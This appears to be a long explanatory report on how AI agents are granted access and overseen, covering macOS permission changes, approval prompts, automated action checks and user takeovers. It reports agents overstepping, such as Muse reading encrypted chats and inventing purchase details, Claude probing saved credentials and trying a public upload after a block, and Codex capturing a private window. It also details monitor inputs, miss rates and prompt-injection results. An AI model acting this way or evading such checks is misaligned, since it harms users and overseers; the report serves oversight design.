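On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the statement at length. Apple said that the permission existed so that backup apps could work, and that some developers were using it to expose people's data without their full understanding. Granting it would in future require "very explicit user action". Apple expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable. It added that an app that reads a user's messages also affects the people who sent them, who have had no chance to agree.

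Apple did not name Meta, but Gruber and Heer read the statement as a response to Muse. Gruber thinks many people misunderstand Mac permissions because they are used to the iPhone. An iPhone app cannot read its user's iMessages even if the user agrees to everything it requests, while agreeing to everything a Mac app requests may give it access to almost everything on the disk.

The new controls arrived on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps for granting Full Disk Access:

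1. The user finds the app on the disk and adds it to a list in the settings.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default. The other option is "Bypass System Protections".
3. A user who chooses to bypass the protections must click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. The button that turns on Full Disk Access then becomes available. The user clicks it, enters their password and confirms the change.

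Apple also split a second broad permission. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a description of the old version as a single switch that let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. The new version has one setting for assistive technology and another for apps that automate work. With the second, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

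Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access would keep it until the user changed the setting.

Two days later, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), which reported on internal posts by Meta employees. The posts described Muse reading encrypted messages, inventing information about purchases and sending users chats that seemed meant for other people. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by then. Meta called the cases isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

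Reuters also found that Muse could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without a direct connection to it. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) identifies notifications as the route on Android phones. Encryption protects a message between devices, but the recipient's phone has to display it as readable text. According to *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an iPhone blocked the same requests, and Apple had already restricted the route on the Mac. Meta replied that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions users had explicitly granted.

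Meta's reply may be accurate, but it does not show that users understood what they had granted. Someone who allows an agent to read notifications may be thinking of delivery updates and calendar reminders, but the permission also covers private messages if they appear there. A clear request would name the kinds of content an app could read as well as the feature it would use.

In the third beta of Apple's macOS 27.3, apps can request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, according to Pandey (2026), *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*, reports that the requests show how many emails or messages the app could reach. Someone who would agree to share "Mail" without much thought may hesitate on learning that this means 40,000 messages.

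### Objections from developers and expert users

Broad access has legitimate uses. Backup software has to copy everything, and security software has to scan it. Heer also gives Full Disk Access to disk utilities, a design app and Terminal, to avoid repeated permission requests while moving between drives. Gruber uses several apps that can't work properly without it, and worried in October that Apple would make him authorize each use.

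The November version removed much of this worry because experts could still grant full access with a few extra clicks. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, calls it an improvement on the old system. Viticci also suggests that narrower permissions could lead more people to use agents, since someone who distrusts Meta or OpenAI could limit that company's software to a few folders.

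Developers had more practical complaints. In November, apps had no way to request the folders they needed from macOS, so developers had to explain the settings to each user and hope the user chose correctly. The folder requests in the third test version seem to solve this problem. Tsai also wanted an option to give an app read-only access to files. In the hotel booking example, the agent could then read the old confirmation but not alter or delete it.

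Another developer quoted by Tsai doubted that apps would handle every combination of permissions users might choose. If the traveller allows Mail but not Calendar, a well-designed agent would find the dates in the confirmation email or explain that it could not check the calendar. A badly designed one might fail halfway through, and the traveller might then grant full access just to make it work.

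The new menu bar indicator annoyed some early testers, and there was no obvious way to dismiss it. One complained that it appeared even for window managers, which are apps that arrange windows. If the indicator is almost always there, users may stop noticing it, and it would then do little to alert them when an agent takes control unexpectedly.

Apple's permission rules also raise a concern about competition, because its own assistant, Siri, has similarly broad access to the Mac but does not go through the same process. Heer does not believe Apple acted to protect Siri, but points out that stricter rules still put rival agents at a disadvantage. Heer would rather have lawmakers set the rules than a company that competes with the apps it restricts.

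Narrow access still makes sense as the default despite these objections. Most people booking a hotel do not need an agent that can read the whole disk, and those who do can still choose one. The extra warnings are less certain to improve decisions, since a person who already clicks "OK" to everything might click several red buttons just as quickly. Making "Choose Folders" the default is more likely to help because it protects people who do not read carefully.

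### Gemini, Muse and Siri

Products for the Mac differ in what they ask the user to decide.

| Product | How the user limits access | A gap that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Chooses which apps it can access | An allowed browser may be logged in to the user's bank or email |
| Muse | Turns on connectors in Muse and grants permissions in macOS | A broad device permission can expose an app that has no connector |
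| Siri | Excludes the apps it should not access | Apps the user has not thought about remain available |

Google's approach is the easiest to apply to a single task, because the traveller can allow a browser and leave out Messages. Google also promises that users can watch each step and approve key actions, but unlike the choice of apps, those controls require attention while the agent works. Since a browser can reach so much, the traveller would be safer still with a separate profile logged in only to the booking site.

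According to Meta, Muse can read Messages only when both the connector and the Mac permission are on. Two switches should be safer than one, because a mistake with either leaves the other in place. They can also confuse people. Someone who turns off the connector may think they have blocked every route, and after the dispute they would have to check both settings to find out what went wrong.

Siri reverses the default, so the user has to think of each app they want to keep private. This makes Siri more useful from the start, but it requires the most foresight from the people least likely to open the settings. With Gemini's approach, forgetting an app interrupts the task. For an agent that can make payments, that is usually better than leaving the agent with access the user meant to block.

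### The narrower question in chat

In a chat window, scope depends mostly on which files and accounts the user has connected. The traveller could paste the hotel's cancellation notice, attach the confirmation as a file or connect their whole mailbox. Pasting and attaching expose only what the traveller chose. Connecting the mailbox saves them from looking for the notice but may expose years of unrelated email.

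A connected mailbox also brings in text from anyone who has written to the traveller, including people they do not trust. If the assistant can only reply in the chat, injected text mainly threatens the quality of its answers. If it can also send email or change a calendar, it is an agent, even though it still looks like a chat window. The traveller should check which permissions the connection grants before connecting an account, since a button labelled "Connect" may cover both reading and sending.

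Private information can also leak when the system takes no action on the user's computer. The Muse users who received other people's chats did not need to have given it control of a Mac. Meta also trains its models on conversations with Muse by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Attaching one file is usually enough for a question about one cancelled booking.

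## Approving individual actions

An agent restricted to one booking site can still book the wrong room. An approval prompt lets the user refuse before the agent pays, but it helps only if the user reads it and knows enough to judge the booking.

### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

Some products ask for approval much more often than others. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the internet, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often in its standard mode because it can edit files and run routine commands in its own workspace without permission. It asks before using the internet or a file outside the workspace. OpenAI also requires approval for any connected tool's action labeled "destructive", a safeguard that depends on the tool's developer applying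 the label correctly.

Users can choose when ChatGPT asks for approval to act in a connected app, such as an email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that make it ask before every action, including reading, only before making changes, only before riskier actions, such as those that are hard to undo or expose sensitive information, or never. The prompt describes the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow future actions too.

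To answer well, the traveller needs to know what clicking "Allow" will do, whether that matches their request, and what they could lose if the action is wrong. A prompt for a hotel payment can show nearly all of this. Programmers often have a harder decision, because a command might delete everything in a folder identified only by a placeholder, and the prompt then doesn't show which files would be deleted. Claude Code's automated action check blocks such a command by default if it can't determine which folder the placeholder stands for. A person answering the same prompt would have to look up the folder themselves.

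Some prompts also combine two decisions. When Claude Code asks about a command, one option can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and hands later decisions to the automated check. A programmer in a hurry may choose it after thinking only about the command.

### Approval fatigue and its workarounds

Approval prompts add up quickly. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Many such requests are for ordinary actions, such as fetching a web page or running a short script.

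Users approve nearly all the actions they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks many of these users are clicking by reflex.

A high approval rate isn't enough to show that reviewers are approving actions carelessly because they are tired. If 99% of actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of actions. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, also approves about 99%.

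Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are clearly willing to say no. But users often reject a plan to revise it. The button is labeled "No, keep planning", and someone who likes four steps out of five might well press it. There is much less to revise in a command. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with them than with commands, but some of the gap would remain even if nobody were tired of approving actions.

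Users' workarounds are better evidence that prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allowed any command at 5%, and rules that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python at another 43%. The two kinds of rule are almost the same in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

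Other users turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users had a rule allowing every command that begins with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off.

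A product that asks users to approve every action can therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks about only a few. Its designers have to count the people who stopped using the prompts as well as those who answer them carefully.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people who do answer approval prompts would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the test. Once in each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

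The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated action check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
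| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from the check and then from the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught about one in twenty of the commands that the check missed.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

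More than 80% of testers approved the command even near the start, which fatigue can't explain. They may not have understood it, and they had no stake in the project, since the files weren't theirs and nobody would lose any work. A programmer looking after their own company's database would probably be more careful, but the study can't show how much more.

The test also favoured the check in some ways. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for because they did not come from the agent's own work. An action that goes slightly too far while pursuing a real request is harder to judge. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

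Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if people let Claude work for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Even so, these objections can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. The check caught about 83% of real cases where Claude had gone too far, so to match it, a person would need about six times the average tester's catch rate. A careful programmer might manage that for the first few prompts of the day. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

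### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

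Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The study covers real projects with real owners, which fills the largest gap in the experiment. But users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, and people who follow that advice would use manual sessions more for work where a mistake is serious. Users may also have knowingly accepted some of the harm in manual sessions, since they can approve a drastic step they had not requested.

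The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often each kind of session is flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatically checked ones, then out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious unrequested harm, which would reverse the ranking. Automatically checked sessions may also be longer, giving more chances for something to go wrong, which would make the check's lower figure more impressive. On balance, the result makes it less likely that the experiment was misleading, but it can't show that the check causes a 60% drop in harm.

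### How the check decides

Claude Code puts each proposed action through a fixed order of tests:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. In auto mode, it ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python program.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of such files.
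3. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, the second model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it evaluates the same information again with written reasoning, and this second answer replaces the first.

The second model receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead the second model to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of pages and files, which might contain prompt injections. When Anthropic put this material back, the second model missed more actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with this material, the second model missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that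 users had plainly requested.

A check that leaves out the page contents cannot verify some of the agent's choices. If a traveller asks for the nearest room under $150 and the agent books the Harbour, the check cannot verify that the Harbour is the nearest, because it has not received the search results. It could still stop the agent from sending a passport scan to a company the traveller never mentioned.

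The check compares the action with a list of block rules and a few exceptions, then determines whether the user has consented, by a strict standard. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) does not authorize deleting a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission, which is also the safer reading of "Can you get it for those nights?" To lift a block, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

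Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before publishing anything. The check enforces such a limit until the user lifts it. But the software may shorten a long conversation and lose the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything the agent must never do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had approved. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

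Besides changing the approval prompts, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A programmer can usually revise the code afterwards, but a traveller with a vague request would not be asked whether price or location matters more, and checking each action would not reveal that preference.

### When the check blocks an action

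timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, describes a typical block. Claude failed to upload an article and suspected that the computer was using the wrong one of two accounts. It tried to look through the saved passwords to find out. The check refused and gave "Credential Exploration" as the reason. Claude then wrote out two commands for timwei to run by hand, and the upload worked.

When the check blocks an action, the agent normally receives instructions to find a safer route and not to work around the refusal. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. At Anthropic, after a report once failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, the user has to leave auto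 mode or run the command personally.

If the check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the check returns no result, perhaps because of a technical fault, Claude Code refuses the action.

Returning to manual approval gives the hardest cases to people, who did worse as reviewers in Anthropic's experiment. People may do better here because the prompt is unusual and follows several refusals, but Anthropic has published no figures on this.

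### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Whether the check is accurate enough depends partly on how rare dangerous actions are. Anthropic measured how often it wrongly blocked harmless actions, using 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and how often it missed dangerous ones, using 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%.

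Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. The table applies Anthropic's rates to them.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 |
| Person, at the testers' average rate | 1.4 | Unknown |
| Person, at the testers' rate after 50 prompts | 0.5 | Unknown |

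The full check blocks about 48 actions, of which eight are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the check wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous instead of ten, about 98% of the blocks would be mistakes, even though the check would be no less accurate.

The second stage prevents about 800 wrong blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. That is a good trade if the action deletes a test file, but a terrible one if it wipes a customer database. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

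If the user were shown all 48 blocked actions and approved them at the testers' average rate, they would allow about seven of the eight dangerous ones, and most of the check's benefit would disappear. People might pay more attention to 48 prompts than to thousands, but nobody has tested this here. Until someone does, having the agent look for another route is the better default.

These rates are rough. Seventeen per cent of 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figures also date from March, when an older model ran the check. Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the check with invented dangerous actions. After Anthropic made changes, the share of these that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improved check also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so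 the changes did more than patch known examples. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has an automated check called Auto-review, which covers only actions that would cross the boundary of the agent's workspace and would otherwise need the user's approval. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the boundary and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user would have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

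According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions along with their results. OpenAI leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer therefore has facts that Anthropic's check lacks, such as the price on a page, but it is also exposed to any injected text on that page. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

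Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the retry goes through Auto-review again and may fail. OpenAI's override is therefore narrower than Claude Code's, which returns the user to ordinary prompts.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or steal data. That rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they thought many of the additional misses were not serious. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real cases.

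Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check at all, so the check had very little to stop. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. In this test, OpenAI's check made the larger difference, although Anthropic's product was safer overall. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

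Auto-review is optional. According to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, users of the ChatGPT desktop app should start with manual approval for most tasks, and they have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Even with Auto-review on, users still get the prompts that ask whether an agent may operate a particular app on their computer. For agents that run continuously within the company, OpenAI combines Auto-review with monitoring, a restricted workspace and separate identities for the agents.

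### From code to everything else

Anthropic has moved faster. It first offered auto mode as an optional preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that auto mode became the default for Claude Code's main subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and timwei reported that it became the default for the remaining plans on 25 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

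Anthropic says that its published data concern only Claude Code. In programming, most actions are commands that a model can read in full, and programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files. On a booking site, the action may be a click at a point on the screen, and the click's meaning depends on a page that Claude Code's check would not receive. The extension may still be an improvement on prompts that people approve without reading, but the evidence for it comes from programming.

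Anthropic does not leave every decision to the check. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting anything, whatever the user has allowed. The agent also needs explicit permission before it enters sensitive information or changes permission settings. The traveller could have Claude find the room and fill in the dates, but would have to pay for it themselves. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, the user must click "Allow" before anything is permanently deleted, even with all other approvals switched off, according to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a training course that quotes Anthropic's help pages.

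### Which prompts to keep

Users should still approve payments, messages to other people and permanent deletions themselves, even in a product with a good automated check. These actions are hard to undo, and the right decision often depends on something only the user knows. A check can confirm that a traveller asked for a hotel, but not that they would rather pay $30 more than lose free cancellation.

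These actions are also fairly rare. Booking a hotel may involve dozens of clicks but only one payment. If the agent has asked permission for every search and filter, the user may click "Allow" on the payment out of habit.

The wording should let the user answer without looking anything up. The examples below use the hotel, the keyboard sale that went wrong with Muse, and a folder of old travel documents.

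| Action | Hard to answer | Easier to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Allow the agent to click Confirm?" | "Pay the Harbour $420 with the card ending 4417? Three nights, Friday 5 March to Monday 8 March. **No refund**, although you asked for free cancellation." |
| Message | "Allow the agent to reply to the buyer?" | "Send this to Sam? 'You can collect the keyboard from 12 Mill Lane at six.' **This gives Sam your home address.**" |
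| Deletion | "Allow the agent to tidy the Travel folder?" | "Permanently delete 214 files from Travel? You changed 12 of them this week. **You cannot get them back.**" |

Better approval prompts show the exact amount, recipient or number of files, and anything that conflicts with the user's request. A button labelled "Pay $420" is clearer than one labelled "Allow". When the action is sending a message, the user should be able to edit the text first, since only one line may be wrong.

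The software should take these details from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it. An agent that has misread the dates will confidently describe the wrong booking. A prompt can also show one command while the computer runs another, which Anthropic's experiment depended on. Such mismatches are easy to avoid with an email, because the software can display the actual text and address. They are harder to avoid with a click on a web page, because the software has to read the price and dates from the same page that may have misled the agent.

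The approval prompt should appear when the details are final, and approval of a $420 payment should not cover a later price of $465. A payment prompt also should not offer "Always allow", an option OpenAI leaves out for actions that need additional safety review.

None of the studies here compared wordings, so these recommendations are based on what the user needs to know. A company could test them the way Anthropic tested its commands, by occasionally showing a wrong date or amount in a harmless trial and counting how many people notice.

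## Watching the agent and taking over

Approval prompts cover only the actions the software is designed to ask about. An agent can spend several minutes searching the wrong part of the city without triggering a prompt, because searching does no harm. A traveller who is watching can step in if they recognize the mistake in time.

### Controls during a run

| Control | What it does | Hotel example | Main limit |
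|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | Shows the screen the agent is working on | The traveller sees it searching near the airport | Helps only while someone is looking |
| Separate pointer | Distinguishes the agent's clicks from the user's | The agent's pointer moves to a hotel's name | Shows where the agent clicks but not why |
| Progress notice | Reports a completed step or a problem | "Found three rooms under $150" | The agent may have done the step wrongly |
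| Pause | Holds the agent's next action | The traveller reads the cancellation terms | The website carries on changing |
| Message | Corrects the agent while it keeps control | "Stay within walking distance of the station" | The agent may not get back on track |
| Takeover | Gives the user the mouse and keyboard | The traveller signs in to the booking site | The agent may not know what the user changed |
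| Stop | Ends the run | The traveller abandons the search | Completed actions stay in place |

In April 2026, OpenAI gave Codex its own pointer on the Mac, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026) reported. Several agents can work in parallel while the user does something else, but sharing one app is harder. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* explains that the agent takes control of the app it is operating, and suggests giving it a different browser from the one the user wants to keep using. It also warns against running two tasks in the same app, because Codex then struggles to keep track of the window. A user who scrolls the page while the agent is reading it could cause similar confusion, so it is safer to pause the agent or take over first.

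OpenAI's products also differ in how closely the user can follow the work. Users can watch and annotate pages in the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, while the cloud browser runs on a remote machine and can continue in the background. When Codex works on the user's own Mac, OpenAI advises staying present for tasks that involve payments, passwords or security settings, and cancelling if Codex starts working in the wrong window.

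### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the agent has found a room at the Harbour, but the booking site requires a login. A careful takeover would go like this:

1. The agent pauses and asks the traveller to take control. The traveller can also take control without being asked.
2. The software cancels any clicks that the model has requested but the software has not yet performed.
3. The software stops taking screenshots, and the traveller signs in.
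4. The traveller hands control back.
5. The agent takes a new screenshot, compares the page with the plan and chooses its next action.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, describes how a run paused, the user logged in privately, and the agent regained control. The agent then tried to continue where it had stopped, but sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user to repeat the takeover.

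An agent that acts on an outdated view of the page can make mistakes even when nobody has taken over. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a colour-matching game in which an agent chose the cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on orange. A separate monitoring program detected the change and discarded the click, and the agent solved the task with its next one. A takeover can last several minutes, which gives the page far more time to change.

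After a takeover, the agent needs to recheck the signed-in account, dates, number of guests, price and room availability. It also needs to check whether the traveller has already completed the next step. If the traveller paid during the takeover and the agent resumes its old plan, it could book a second room.

A new screenshot shows what is on the page but not what the traveller intended. If they changed the arrival date by hand, an agent with the old date in its plan might change it back. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a research browser extension of the same name that addresses this by recording the user's clicks, typing and scrolling during the takeover. A language model turns the recording into a short list of relevant actions, which the agent reads before it continues.

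That approach conflicts with keeping the takeover private, because a record of everything the user types can include a password. A product could record the new dates but leave out anything typed into a password or card field. It could also ask the traveller for a one-line note, such as "I changed the arrival to Saturday".

### Keeping a password private

In August 2026, OpenAI added a separate sign-in form to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the user's login details go directly to the remote browser, where the model cannot see them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the destination for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the address and a preview of the page, and use a password manager, according to Notebookcheck.

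An agent that cannot see the user's password can still see the account once the user has signed in, and the account may include past bookings and saved cards. The older ChatGPT agent also kept its browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, between sessions. Someone who had signed in for one booking therefore had to sign out or clear the cookies to remove the agent's access.

Privacy is harder to protect when the agent works on the user's own screen. Codex can view the target app's content and interact with its clipboard, and OpenAI advises against tasks that need secrets unless the user is there to approve each step. In the OpenAI forum post *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a user reported that Codex's ordinary screenshot tool timed out in June 2026 and that Codex then captured the whole desktop, including a private browser window. The account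 is unconfirmed, but the failure is worth testing for. If the limited screenshot fails, the software should stop and report the failure instead of taking a wider one.

### How much help an agent needs

CowPilot also provides some evidence on how much of a task a person has to do. The extension highlights and explains the agent's next click, then performs it within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can reject the suggestion, do a few steps by hand and press "resume", as often as they like.

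Three of the researchers did 27 web tasks with the extension. The agent ran on either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

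With GPT-4o, the person did 15.2% of the steps and stepped in 0.73 times per task on average. This small amount of well-placed help almost doubled the agent's success rate. With the smaller model, the person did almost half of the steps, yet the two together still succeeded less often than people working alone.

The 15.2% counts the user's clicks and typing but leaves out the attention they give to watching the agent. If the user considers each of the agent's 6.4 steps for the full five seconds, they spend 32 seconds watching in addition to doing their own step. The participants had also built the system, so they knew how it was likely to fail. The pair's six-point advantage over a person working alone is only about five attempts out of 81, which is weak evidence that the pair does better. Its advantage over the agent working alone is much more convincing.

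Ou and colleagues' participants mostly stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong, such as "Customers" when it needed "Orders". *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports similar reasons. People broke the agent out of loops, corrected it when it ignored a price limit, and helped it with complicated pages. Some also stopped it before it could make a mistake they could not undo. People can spot many of these problems without examining the page closely. An unwanted charge added by a booking page is harder to notice, because the agent appears to be making normal progress.

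### Overseers and manipulative websites

Dark patterns are web designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on the sites. The agents avoided many of the patterns but seldom showed that they recognized them, and no agent explicitly recognized more than six. Two agents noticed the ticked box but left it alone because changing it wasn't part of the task.

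The researchers then recruited 22 people, who did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings they could pause. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when overseeing Operator |
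|---|---|---|
| An extra item in the shopping basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| A forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| An optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 72% | 85% |

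The avoidance rate rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Each rate comes from only about ten to twelve people, so the figures for individual patterns are rough estimates.

The average overstates how much the overseers contributed, because Operator handled the easier decisions itself and left people with the ones they were bad at. When it ran without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers avoided the trap about 98% of the time on those 11 patterns but only 54% of the time on the other five. People working alone avoided those five only 33% of the time, so overseeing the agent still seems to have helped.

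Many overseers avoided traps by cautiously ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as avoiding the trap even if the overseer hadn't noticed the trap, but in real use the traveller's room would still not be booked.

Overseers were also slightly less likely to notice the manipulation, reporting no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

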